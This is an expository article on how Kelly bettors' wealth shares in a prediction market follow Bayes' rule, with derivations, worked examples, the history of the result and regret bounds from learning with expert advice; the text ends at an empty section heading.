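# How the wealth of log-utility traders follows Bayes' rule, and what this says about markets as learners

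## What are Kelly betting and Bayesian updating?

Kelly betting is a rule for deciding how much money to stake on a favourable bet. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956 in a paper on communication channels. Bayesian updating is a way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. It uses Bayes' rule, an elementary theorem of probability that is the basis of Bayesian statistics. Prediction markets are exchanges where people trade contracts on future events. The next section shows that when every trader in such a market follows Kelly's rule, money moves between traders exactly as probability moves between hypotheses under Bayes' rule.

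### Contracts and their prices

The contract pays 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Economists call it an Arrow security. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi, a licensed American exchange. On 7 May 2025, a trader could pay 32 cents for a contract that paid out if US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April, or 72 cents for the opposite contract. Exactly one of the two had to pay out, but together they cost 104 cents because there was a gap between the best offers from the two sides. The theory assumes no such gap and no trading fees, so if the contract on an event costs m, the contract against it costs 1 − m.

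The price m can be treated as a probability because it is the probability at which a trader expects to break even. Someone who thinks the event has probability p expects the contract to pay p dollars on average, so buying looks profitable when p is above m and selling looks profitable when p is below it. In 2004 the economist Charles Manski questioned whether the price also measures what traders as a group believe. He pointed out that if traders stake everything they have whenever they see a profit, a price of 33 cents marks the 67th percentile of their beliefs and may be some way from the average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that the price equals the average belief exactly if traders maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, take the price as given, and hold beliefs unrelated to how rich they are. They found that the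 gap is usually small under other plausible attitudes to risk. Meister (2024), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, still objects to equating prices with probabilities, partly because prices in any financial market also reflect investors' aversion to risk.

Average belief can be wrong. Bürgi and colleagues found that Kalshi's prices were fairly good predictors overall, but people who bought contracts for under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 292 million trades on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket and found a bias in the same direction. More than a month before the outcome, a contract trading at 70 cents corresponded to a probability closer to 75%. Real prices are therefore rough forecasts, but the derivations below only need the price to be a break-even probability.

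### The size of a Kelly bet

Suppose a bettor with wealth 1 gives the event probability p, higher than the price m, and stakes a fraction f of that wealth. The stake buys f/m contracts. If the event happens, the bettor ends with 1 − f + f/m; if it does not, with 1 − f. A Kelly bettor chooses f to maximise the expected logarithm of final wealth:

G(f) = p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

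p(1 − m) / (m + f(1 − m)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Cross-multiplying and collecting the terms in f leaves p − m = f(1 − m), and so

f* = (p − m) / (1 − m)

This is the maximum because the logarithm curves downwards. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) uses the rule in this form. When p is below m, the same calculation for the opposite contract gives a stake of (m − p)/m. When p equals m, the bettor does not bet.

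Suppose a contract costs 25 cents and a bettor with 100 dollars thinks the event is 40% likely. The formula gives a stake of (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or one fifth of the bettor's money. That is 20 dollars, which buys 80 contracts. The bettor ends up with 160 dollars if the event happens and 80 dollars if it doesn't.

The bettor could also place the same bet by splitting all 100 dollars according to belief alone, with 40 on the event and 60 against it. The 40 dollars buy 160 contracts at 25 cents, the 60 dollars buy 80 at 75 cents, and the final wealth is again 160 or 80 dollars. Kelly (1956) noted with some surprise in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* that a gambler who spreads the whole bankroll over the outcomes in this way can ignore the posted odds.

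### Why the logarithm?

If the event has probability 0.40, each dollar staked on the 25-cent contract returns $1.60 on average, so a bettor who cared only about average wealth would stake everything on it. At that probability, other stakes compare as follows.

| Fraction staked | Wealth multiplies by, if the event happens | Wealth multiplies by, if not | Average multiple | Expected log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
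| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.042 |
| 0.2 (Kelly) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.24 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.30 | −0.049 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.60 | minus infinity |

If the bettor repeats the all-in bet ten times, average wealth grows about 110-fold. But that average comes entirely from the case where the event happens all ten times, which has a chance of roughly 1 in 9,500 and turns 100 dollars into more than 100 million. In every other case the bettor ends up with nothing.

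Smaller stakes can also ruin a bettor. After N bets of which W succeed, wealth has multiplied by (1 − f + f/m)^W × (1 − f)^(N − W). The logarithm of this multiple, divided by N, approaches G(f), because W/N approaches p by the law of large numbers. Over a hundred bets with 40 successes, the Kelly stake turns 100 dollars into about 22,400 dollars. Staking half of wealth each time leaves about 72 cents, even though every bet was favourable. In this example, growth turns negative once the stake exceeds about 42% of wealth.

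Kelly reached this result by considering a gambler who receives the results of ball games early, over a noisy private wire, and can still bet at even money. If the wire is right with probability p, the best stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of the gambler's money, which is the formula above with m set to one half. The resulting growth rate, with logarithms to base two, is exactly the rate at which the wire transmits information in Claude Shannon's sense. A wire that is right 70% of the time carries about 0.12 bits per game, so the gambler stakes 40% and doubles the money about every eight or nine games. Kelly argued that in an endless series of bets, this gambler will with probability one get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

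Kelly wrote that the logarithm enters because logarithms add up over repeated bets, not because of how the gambler values money. In his example, a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings should maximise the average return on each dollar. Kelly compared his gambler only with others whose stakes also follow a fixed rule, leaving open how the strategy would do against stakes that change with time or past results.

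Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, closed much of that gap for independent repetitions of a bet with known probabilities. His rival bettors may adjust their stakes based on everything that has happened so far. As the target fortune grows without limit, no rival can expect to reach it sooner than the Kelly bettor, who maximises expected log wealth. The ratio of any rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's settles to a finite limit with an expected value of at most 1. Leaving aside strategies that risk losing everything in one play, this ratio goes to zero if the rival's shortfalls in expected log growth add up without bound. However, Breiman found that a different strategy gives the best chance of reaching a fixed target in a fixed number of coin tosses.

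The theorems about log betting establish what it achieves, mainly in the long run. They don't determine how someone with ten bets left should weigh a fortune against ruin, and Kelly conceded as much about a game that stops. *Investing is Compression* (Stiffelman, 2026) recounts how the economist Paul Samuelson dismissed log utility as one arbitrary preference among many. The paper goes too far in holding that later work by the information theorist Tom Cover proved Samuelson wrong.

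### Updating beliefs about a coin

Bayesian updating can be explained without betting. Suppose a coin came from one of two machines. Coins from machine A land heads with probability 0.4, and coins from machine B with probability 0.8. An observer who has no idea which machine made the coin starts by assigning each hypothesis a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are the prior.

Before the first toss the observer can already forecast it, by averaging the two hypotheses' probabilities for heads according to their weights: ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.6. This average is the Bayesian mixture. Then the coin lands heads. The probability that a hypothesis gave to what happened is its likelihood, here 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. Bayes' rule sets the new probability, the posterior, as

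posterior = prior × likelihood / mixture probability of what happened

B's new weight is 0.5 × 0.8/0.6, or two thirds, and A's is one third. Dividing by the mixture probability makes the new weights add up to one. It also means a hypothesis gains weight exactly when it gave the outcome a higher probability than the mixture did.

The posterior becomes the prior for the next toss, and the mixture forecast for heads is now two thirds. If the second toss lands tails, A's weight rises to 0.6, B's falls to 0.4, and the forecast for heads drops to 0.56. The final weights would be the same if tails had come first, because the order of the tosses doesn't change the product of the likelihoods.

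### Scoring forecasts

Log loss measures how wrong a forecaster was, so it can be used to compare forecasters. It is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a coin lands heads, a forecaster who gave heads a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one who gave it 0.4 has a loss of 0.92. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes most, and a forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of zero has infinite loss.

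Regret over a series of forecasts is the forecaster's total loss minus that of a named benchmark, often the best single forecaster in hindsight. Over the two tosses above, heads then tails, a forecaster who always used A's probabilities would have lost 1.43, and one who always used B's would have lost 1.83. The mixture lost 1.61, so its regret against A, the better of the two, is 0.18.

Regret looks back at outcomes that have happened. Relative entropy, also called KL divergence, measures the loss to expect from using the wrong probabilities. If an event has probability p and a forecaster uses m instead, the expected extra log loss per forecast is

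D(p‖m) = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

When p = 0.40 and m = 0.25, a forecaster who knows p has an expected loss of 0.673 and one who uses m has an expected loss of 0.727. The relative entropy is the difference, 0.054. It is never negative and is zero only when the two probabilities agree. Swapping the probabilities changes it, here to 0.050, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

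### Growth measured as relative entropy

The figure 0.054 has already appeared, as the expected log growth of the Kelly bettor who paid 25 cents for a 40% chance. Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff*, set out the algebra that makes the two numbers equal. Put the Kelly stake back into the bettor's final wealth:

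if the event happens: 1 − f* + f*/m = p/m

if it does not: 1 − f* = (1 − p)/(1 − m)

The expected logarithm of these two multiples is p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)), which is D(p‖m). On each bet, the bettor's log wealth changes by the log loss of the price minus the log loss of the bettor's forecast. *Optimal Gambling Strategies When Testing by Betting* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) connects this to statistical testing. Someone who bets on a coin at even odds is testing the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and growth in their wealth is evidence against it.

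This assumes that the bettor's p is correct. If the event's true probability is r instead, the expected log growth is D(r‖m) − D(r‖p), which Stiffelman derives for races with any number of horses. The bettor makes money only if p is closer to r than the price m is. Suppose the 25-cent contract pays out 30% of the time. The bettor who believed 40% was right that the contract was underpriced, but was off by 0.022 in relative entropy, while the price was off by only 0.006. The Kelly stake therefore loses about 1.5% of wealth per bet in the long run. Such errors are one reason many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount.

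## Why do wealth shares among Kelly bettors follow Bayes' rule?

So far, a single bettor has taken the price m as given. In a market where everyone is a Kelly bettor, the price depends on what they all believe and how much money each of them has. The derivation below gives that price and then shows how each settled bet moves money between the traders. It follows Beygelzimer and colleagues, who model the market as an auctioneer that matches buyers with sellers at one price and neither makes nor loses money.

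### How the price averages beliefs

Suppose trader i has a share w_i of all the traders' wealth, so that the shares add up to 1, and gives the event probability p_i. If p_i is above m, a Kelly bettor stakes a fraction (p_i − m)/(1 − m) of that wealth. Each contract costs m, so the trader buys

q_i = w_i (p_i − m) / (m(1 − m))

contracts. If p_i is below m, the trader stakes (m − p_i)/m of wealth on the opposite contract, which costs 1 − m. That buys w_i (m − p_i)/(m(1 − m)) opposite contracts. Buying an opposite contract for 1 − m brings the same gain or loss as selling the original contract for m, so the formula for q_i covers both cases, with a negative number meaning a sale.

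The market clears when purchases equal sales, which means that the q_i add up to zero. They all have the same divisor, m(1 − m), so it drops out and leaves Σ w_i (p_i − m) = 0. Since the wealth shares add up to 1,

m = Σ w_i p_i

The price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, because a Kelly bettor's demand grows in proportion to wealth and linearly with belief. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz plotted demand for several attitudes to risk, only log utility gave an exactly straight line.

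### What a settled bet does to wealth

As the last section showed, a Kelly bettor's wealth multiplies by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it does not. Trader i therefore ends up with

if the event happens: w_i p_i / m

if it does not: w_i (1 − p_i) / (1 − m)

Sellers' wealth follows the same two formulas, because the calculation for a bet against the event is the same with the outcomes swapped. The traders' new wealth amounts still add up to 1, so they are also the new wealth shares.

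Each term of Bayes' rule has a counterpart in the market.

| In the market | In Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Trader i | Hypothesis i |
| Wealth share before the bet, w_i | Prior probability |
| Trader's probability for what happened, p_i or 1 − p_i | Likelihood |
| Price of the contract that paid out, m or 1 − m | Mixture probability of what happened |
| Wealth share after the bet | Posterior probability |

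The match holds even when a trader gives zero probability to what then happens. The trader has staked everything against that outcome and loses all their wealth. Bayes' rule likewise cuts the probability of a hypothesis that ruled out the outcome to zero, and neither the trader's wealth nor the hypothesis's probability can recover.

The Kelly bettors' wealth follows Bayes' rule whatever the true probability of the event, even if every bettor is badly wrong. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a scheme that combines the forecasts of language models, in which each model's budget tracks its posterior probability. But that proof assumes that the mixture forecast equals the true distribution of outcomes.

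### An example with two traders

Trader A gives the event a probability of 0.8 and trader B gives it 0.4. These are the probabilities of the two coin machines in the last section, with the letters swapped. Each trader has 60 dollars, so the price is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6.

At that price, A stakes (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4, or half, of 60 dollars and gets 50 contracts for 30 dollars. B stakes (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6, or a third, of 60 dollars and gets 50 opposite contracts for 20 dollars. Together they pay 50 dollars, which is exactly what the auctioneer will owe the winner.

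| | Before the bet | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's wealth | $60 | $80 | $30 |
| B's wealth | $60 | $40 | $90 |
| A's share | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| B's share | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Price of the next contract | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

Suppose the event happens, and the traders then bet on another event of the same kind with the same beliefs. At the new price of 0.667, A stakes 32 dollars and B stakes 16. If the second event does not happen, A has 48 dollars and B has 72. Their shares are now 0.4 and 0.6, and the next price is 0.56. The observer of the coin reached the same weights and forecast after one head and one tail.

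### Bets on more than two outcomes

An election with several candidates needs one contract for each candidate. The contract on outcome s has price m_s, and trader i assigns that outcome probability p_i(s). Holding one of each contract guarantees a dollar, so the prices add up to 1. A trader can keep money safe by buying these complete sets, so we can assume that every trader spends all their money.

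If trader i spends a fraction a(s) of wealth on outcome s, wealth multiplies by a(s)/m_s when s occurs. The expected logarithm of this multiple is

Σ_s p_i(s) ln a(s) − Σ_s p_i(s) ln m_s

The trader cannot control the second sum. The first is largest when a(s) = p_i(s), because any other split lowers the sum by the relative entropy between p_i and a. So Kelly's method of splitting wealth by belief, whatever the prices, works for any number of outcomes. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) says the trader should "bet its beliefs".

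Together the traders spend Σ w_i p_i(s) on outcome s, which buys Σ w_i p_i(s)/m_s contracts at price m_s. If s occurs, these contracts must pay out all the money in the market, which is 1. So m_s = Σ w_i p_i(s), and trader i's wealth becomes w_i p_i(s)/m_s, which matches Bayes' rule.

In the lecture slides *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, Lawrence Blume (2011) shows that when the market clears, the price of each contract is the wealth-weighted average of the fractions of wealth that traders invest in it. This holds whatever the traders' motives. Log utility is needed only to make those fractions equal to the traders' beliefs.

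Suppose trader C gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while trader D gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the two have equal wealth, the prices are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the first candidate wins, C's share of the wealth rises from a half to five sixths, and if the third wins, it falls to a quarter. If the second wins, neither trader gains or loses money, because both gave that result the same probability, so it isn't evidence for either over the other. The rule also holds when traders learn only that the true outcome is in some group of outcomes, a case that matters for logical induction.

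### A hundred traders who never change their minds

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors. They gave each bettor 1% of the wealth and a fixed belief about the probability of a repeated event, chosen at random between 0 and 1. The event's true probability was 0.5. Over 150 bets, the price stayed very close to the frequency with which the event had occurred so far.

The researchers also examined how wealth was distributed after 15 bets, when the event had occurred 10 times. Applying the wealth formula 15 times shows that a trader with belief p has wealth proportional to p^10 × (1 − p)^5. A statistician who starts out treating all values of p as equally likely, and then sees 10 successes and 5 failures, arrives at a posterior of the same shape, a Beta distribution with parameters 11 and 6. In the simulation, the traders' wealth plotted against their beliefs lay almost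 perfectly on that curve. With infinitely many traders and evenly spread beliefs, the fit would be exact.

The curve peaks at a belief of two thirds, the observed frequency. If beliefs are evenly spread, a trader at the peak has about 3.4 times their starting wealth, a trader with a belief of 0.5 has about 1.5 times, and a trader with a belief of 0.3 has lost about 95%. The price of the next contract is close to the average of the Beta distribution, 11/17 or 0.65. This is slightly below the observed frequency because traders with low beliefs still hold some of the money.

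The price moved only because money passed from less accurate traders to more accurate ones, whose bets then counted for more. No individual trader learned anything. The trader who believed 0.3 at the start still believes it after losing almost everything, and makes the next bet on that basis.

Because the price is an average of the traders' beliefs, it can't lie outside their range. If A and B keep betting on events that happen 90% of the time, A will end up with nearly all the money and the price will settle near 0.8. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and his Cornell colleague David Easley explain that if one of these traders has the correct belief, that trader's wealth share approaches 1 and the price approaches the true probability. If nobody is right and one trader's belief is closest to the truth in relative entropy, the money goes to that trader and the price stays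 wrong.

All of this still holds if p_i changes from one bet to the next, for instance because the trader is a Bayesian who updates on past results. The formula then uses the probabilities the trader held at the time of each bet. Since no wealth share can exceed 1, the same formula limits how much worse the market's forecasts can be than those of its best trader, which is the subject of the next section.

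### Kelly bettors among other traders

Real markets also contain people who do not follow Kelly's rule. Their bets can push the price away from the Kelly bettors' average belief. But a Kelly bettor's wealth still multiplies by p_i/m or (1 − p_i)/(1 − m), however the price came about. In a comparison of two Kelly bettors, i and j, the price cancels. If the event happens,

new w_i / new w_j = (w_i / w_j) × (p_i / p_j)

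and if it does not, the last factor is (1 − p_i)/(1 − p_j). This is Bayes' rule in its odds form, where the new odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose reckless buyers push the price in the two-trader example up to 0.7. If the event happens, A ends up with about 69 dollars and B with about 34. If it does not, A has 40 dollars and B has 120. The ratios are still 2 to 1 and 1 to 3, as they were at a price of 0.6. But the traders' combined wealth changes. It falls from 120 dollars to about 103 if the event happens, because they lose money to the reckless buyers, and rises to 160 if it does not, because they win money from them.

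Beygelzimer and colleagues observed this pattern in simulations, but the algebra shows that it must hold. The pattern does not imply that the price is a good forecast, because the price is no longer the Bayesian mixture. Beygelzimer and colleagues also point out that the other traders may be better forecasters than the Kelly bettors. A trader who correctly believes that an event is 90% likely, and bets everything on it each time, goes broke the first time it doesn't happen. The money may then go to a Kelly bettor with less accurate beliefs, which makes the price less accurate too.

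### What the result assumes about traders and markets

Wealth shares follow Bayes' rule only if the traders are price takers. With only two traders this is hard to believe, since A could lower the price by buying less. Suppose A knows how many contracts B will sell at each price and chooses the quantity that maximises A's own expected log wealth, while B still takes the price as given. A then buys about 35 contracts instead of 50, and the price is about 0.545 instead of 0.6. A's share rises to 0.63 if the event happens and falls to 0.34 if it does not, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.67 and 0.25.

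The problem is smaller in a market of many small traders, because each one has little effect on the price. Even when wealth shares don't follow Bayes' rule, accurate traders may still tend to get richer. Massari (2020), in *Price Probabilities*, cites a finding by the economist Patrick Leoni that markets still select the most accurate trader when some traders take their own effect on prices into account.

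The traders must also stick to their own beliefs and not use the price to infer what the others know. When A sees a price of 0.6, A could conclude that another trader has information A lacks, and become less confident. If all traders are fully rational and share the same prior, economists' no-trade theorems imply that they won't bet against each other at all, because an offer to bet suggests that the person making it knows something the other doesn't.

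*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) separates three ways in which a market price can become a good forecast. The price can balance different opinions, wealth can move to the people with better opinions, and people can learn from the price what others know. The Bayesian result covers the first two but not the third. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley explain why the third is hard to add. To work out what others know from a price that weights beliefs by wealth, a trader has to know how wealth is distributed, which they call "a bit of a stretch". If prices did reveal everything, better information would bring no advantage, so wealth would not tend to move towards the people who have it.

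The match with Bayes' rule also requires a contract for every outcome that traders disagree about. In the election example, C and D disagreed sharply about the first and third candidates and agreed about the second. If the exchange listed only a contract on the second candidate, they would not trade. A win for the first candidate would be strong evidence in favour of C, but each trader would still have half the money. When traders also decide how much to save, missing contracts can even drive those with correct beliefs out of the market. Blume and Easley describe examples in which over-optimistic traders bid up the price of an asset, and traders with correct beliefs respond by spending more now and saving less, which eventually drives them out.

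Spending affects wealth shares even if there are contracts on everything. In Blume and Easley's model, each trader consumes part of their wealth each round and invests the rest. With log utility, the invested fraction equals the trader's discount factor, a number below 1 that measures patience. If everyone has the same discount factor, spending shrinks all wealth in the same proportion and the shares still follow Bayes' rule. But a trader who spends an extra 2% of wealth per round falls behind an equally accurate rival by a factor of about 7.5 over 100 rounds. Someone who read the wealth shares as posterior probabilities would mistake this gap for evidence that the rival's beliefs were more accurate.

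Income causes a similar problem. Blume and Easley avoid it by including the present value of all future earnings in a trader's starting wealth. That works only if people can sell claims on their future income. On an actual exchange, a trader who deposits last month's salary gains influence over the price without having predicted anything.

The price equals the mixture probability only if the event doesn't make the traders as a group richer or poorer. Norman (2026), in *Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs*, and Massari both start from economies in which total wealth is the same in every outcome. Suppose instead that a recession would halve everyone's wealth, and that all traders think it 20% likely. A contract that pays $1 in a recession is valuable as insurance, because a dollar is worth more to people who have less. With log utility, it costs 33 cents rather than 20.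 Wealth shares still follow Bayes' rule, because the recession reduces every trader's final wealth by the same proportion.

The derivation also assumes that each trader starts a round with no open bets. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) derives the clearing price for traders who already hold contracts and trade again before settlement, adding a term for those holdings. Everything above also assumes log utility. Other preferences, covered in later sections, change both the price and how wealth moves.

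### Where the result came from

Economists described the idea informally before the theorem was proved. Paul Cootner, who edited a well-known collection of papers on stock prices, wrote in 1964 that traders who forecast consistently better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would carry more and more weight and bring the price closer to the true value. Milton Friedman had made a similar argument about firms in 1953, saying that competition would remove those that did not behave as if they maximised profits. Blume and Easley later named this idea the market selection hypothesis.

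The pricing half of the result comes from the financial economist Mark Rubinstein. He asked when a market of people who disagree behaves like one person with a single set of beliefs. Norman credits Rubinstein's *An aggregation theorem for securities markets* (1974) and a 1976 paper with the answer for log utility. When traders have log utility, the market has a "consensus belief", a weighted average of their individual beliefs. Norman adds that the "composite beliefs" of the 1974 paper are the special case in which everyone has equal weight.

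Rubinstein's theorem describes prices for a given distribution of wealth. Blume and Easley (1992), in *Evolution and market behavior*, studied how that distribution changes. They allowed traders to follow any rule for saving and investing, whether or not it maximised anything. If exactly one trader's rule gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader ends up with all the wealth and prices reflect that rule alone. A trader achieves the highest possible growth rate by saving at least as much as anyone else and investing in proportion to the true probabilities, as a patient trader with log utility and correct beliefs does. Some rational traders with other preferences do worse, and can lose out to traders whose rules are not rational.

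Neither of these results quite says that wealth follows Bayes' rule. Blume and Easley trace that reading to another of their papers, *Economic Natural Selection* (1993). Massari credits both that paper and Rubinstein's 1974 paper. The version for prediction markets came in 2012, when Beygelzimer and colleagues presented their pricing theorem as a simpler derivation of Rubinstein's. They were writing for computer scientists, who had been studying the same update rule as a way to combine expert advice.

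## How close does the market come to its best trader?

Prediction with expert advice is a game between a learner, a group of experts and whatever produces the outcomes. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, date the idea to the late 1980s. Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014), in *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*, set out the rules formally. In each round the experts announce their forecasts, the learner sees them and makes its own, and then the outcome becomes known. A loss function turns each forecast into a penalty. The learner tries to keep its total loss close to that of the best expert, without knowing in advance which expert that will be.

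The learner assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from. They may be random, or an adversary who has seen all the forecasts may choose them to hurt the learner as much as possible. Koolen and de Rooij (2008) sum this up in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* with the slogan "we do not understand the data". A prediction market fits the game if we treat the traders as the experts and the price as the learner's forecast.

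### Updating the weights

The standard method gives each expert a weight and changes it after every round:

w_i ← w_i exp(−η ℓ_i) / Z

Here ℓ_i is expert i's loss in that round, η is the learning rate, and Z makes the new weights add up to 1. This is the multiplicative-weights update. The best-known algorithm that uses it is Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) describes Hedge as a generalisation of Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm and treats the starting weights as a prior over the experts.

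If the loss is log loss and the event happens, ℓ_i is −ln(p_i), so exp(−ℓ_i) is p_i. With η = 1, the new weight is w_i p_i / Z, where Z = Σ w_i p_i is the price m. If the event does not happen, the same steps give w_i (1 − p_i)/(1 − m). Both updates follow Bayes' rule, and wealth moves between Kelly bettors in the same way.

The exponential may look arbitrary, but Reid and colleagues show what it achieves. The new weights w′ are the ones that minimise

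Σ w′_i ℓ_i + D(w′‖w) / η

The first term is small if the weight moves to experts who did well in the latest round. The second term, the relative entropy between the new weights and the old, is small if the weights hardly change. Bayes' rule balances the two terms for log loss with η = 1, and a smaller η makes the weights change less.

### A bound on the market's regret

Let L be the total log loss of the price over T bets, and L_i the total log loss of trader i. As the first section showed, each bet changes the logarithm of a Kelly bettor's wealth by the price's loss minus the bettor's own. After T bets, trader i therefore has

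w_i exp(L − L_i)

The bets only move money between traders, so total wealth stays at 1, and no trader can own more than all of it. This means that w_i exp(L − L_i) ≤ 1. Taking logarithms gives

L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i)

where w_i is the share that trader i had at the start. Beygelzimer and colleagues present this as the market version of a well-known theorem in learning theory. The proof contains no probabilities of outcomes, so the bound holds for any sequence of events and any sequence of beliefs, even if an enemy of the market picks both.

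With 100 equally rich traders, the market price's total log loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). This limit doesn't depend on the number of bets, so over 10,000 bets it comes to less than 0.0005 nats per bet. It grows slowly with the number of traders, reaching 6.91 nats for 1,000 traders and 13.8 for a million.

The worst case can happen. Suppose 99 of the 100 traders are certain that the first event will not occur and one is certain that it will. The contract costs 1 cent. If the event occurs, the price's loss on that bet is 4.61 nats, and the one correct trader takes all the money. From then on, the price matches that trader's forecasts. Usually the regret is smaller, because several traders do about equally well. If ten traders tie for first, their combined wealth still cannot exceed 1, so the limit drops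 to ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

The formula for wealth also shows that the market's regret to a trader is the logarithm of the factor by which that trader's wealth has grown. In the simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, with evenly spread beliefs and 10 successes in 15 bets, the best trader's wealth grew about 3.4-fold, so the market's regret to that trader was ln 3.4, or about 1.2 nats. The market's prices can be much worse than a Kelly bettor's forecasts only if that bettor has become much richer.

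This argument only requires trader i to be a Kelly bettor, because the formula for that trader's wealth doesn't depend on how the others bet. Even in a market full of reckless buyers, the price can't predict much worse than a Kelly bettor who started with a reasonable share of the money. But the argument also assumes that nobody goes into debt or brings in new money. If the reckless buyers keep topping up their accounts, neither total wealth nor the regret is bounded.

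### Why other losses are harder

Suppose the learner picks one of N experts each round and incurs that expert's loss, which is between 0 and 1. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, shows that a learner who picks by a deterministic rule can do very badly. With two experts, an adversary who knows the rule can give the chosen expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0 each round. After T rounds the learner has lost T, while the better expert has lost at most T/2. The learner can avoid this by picking at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, provided the adversary must set the losses before the draw.

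Part of the proof from the last section still works. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the total weight by Z = Σ w_i exp(−η ℓ_i), and no expert's weight can exceed the total. If we call −(1/η) ln Z the mix loss of a round, the same steps show that the total mix loss over all rounds is at most L_i + ln(1/w_i)/η.

With log loss and η = 1, Z is the price of what happened, so the mix loss is simply the loss of the price. A learner who picks an expert at random has an expected loss of Σ w_i ℓ_i, which is usually larger than the mix loss. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, limits the difference to η/8 per round. If the N experts start with equal weights, this gives

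expected regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8

Lowering η increases the first term, because the learner takes longer to find the best expert, but shrinks the second, because the learner reacts less strongly to each round. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which limits the regret to √(T ln N / 2). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this version to Freund and Schapire. Textbooks often prove a limit twice as large, √(2T ln N), because the proof is easier. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) does so and leaves the sharper version as an exercise.

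For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the sharper limit on regret is 152, compared with 4.61 for log loss. Better analysis would not lower this limit, because Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that an adversary can force the regret of multiplicative weights up to √(T ln N / 2). They also showed that varying the learning rate over time can reduce the worst-case regret by at most a third.

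The square root of T comes from luck. Suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin each round, while one expert always predicts heads and the other always predicts tails. No learner can expect to be right more than half the time. But after 10,000 tosses, one side will typically have come up about 40 times more than the expected 5,000, so the expert who predicted that side will have about 40 more correct predictions than the learner can expect. This lead grows with the square root of the number of tosses.

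Volodya Vovk identified the losses that avoid this problem. A loss is η-mixable if, for every set of expert forecasts and weights, the learner can make a forecast whose loss is no greater than the mix loss, whatever the outcome. Vovk's aggregating algorithm makes that forecast in each round, and with equal starting weights its regret never exceeds ln N / η. As Reid and colleagues explain, Vovk also proved the converse, that a constant bound is possible only if the loss is η-mixable for some η. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) adds that if a loss is not η-mixable for a particular η, no strategy can guarantee regret of at most ln N / η.

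Log loss is mixable with η = 1, and the learner needs to forecast with the Bayesian mixture. Other losses are also mixable. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (2021) lists the same η = 1 for the loss ½(1 − p)², where p is the probability given to what happened. Vovk and Zhdanov proved that the Brier score, the squared error that people often use to grade forecasters, is mixable for any number of outcomes. They used their algorithm to predict football and tennis matches.

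Absolute loss, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, is not mixable. Orabona proves this with two equally weighted experts, one forecasting 0 and the other 1. Whether the outcome is 0 or 1, one expert has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1. With η = 1, the mix loss is −ln(½ + ½e^(−1)), or about 0.38. The learner would need a forecast within 0.38 of both 0 and 1, but every forecast is at least ½ away from one of them. A smaller η raises the mix loss towards ½ but never reaches it, so no η works.

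The difference comes from the curvature of the loss. When A says 0.8, B says 0.4 and the event happens, their log losses average 0.57, while the average forecast, 0.6, has a log loss of 0.51. Under absolute loss, the two experts lose 0.2 and 0.6, and the average forecast loses 0.4, the same as their average loss. With log loss, averaging helps the learner whenever the experts disagree, and this gain is enough to offset what the learner loses while finding out who is best.

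### A trader for every belief

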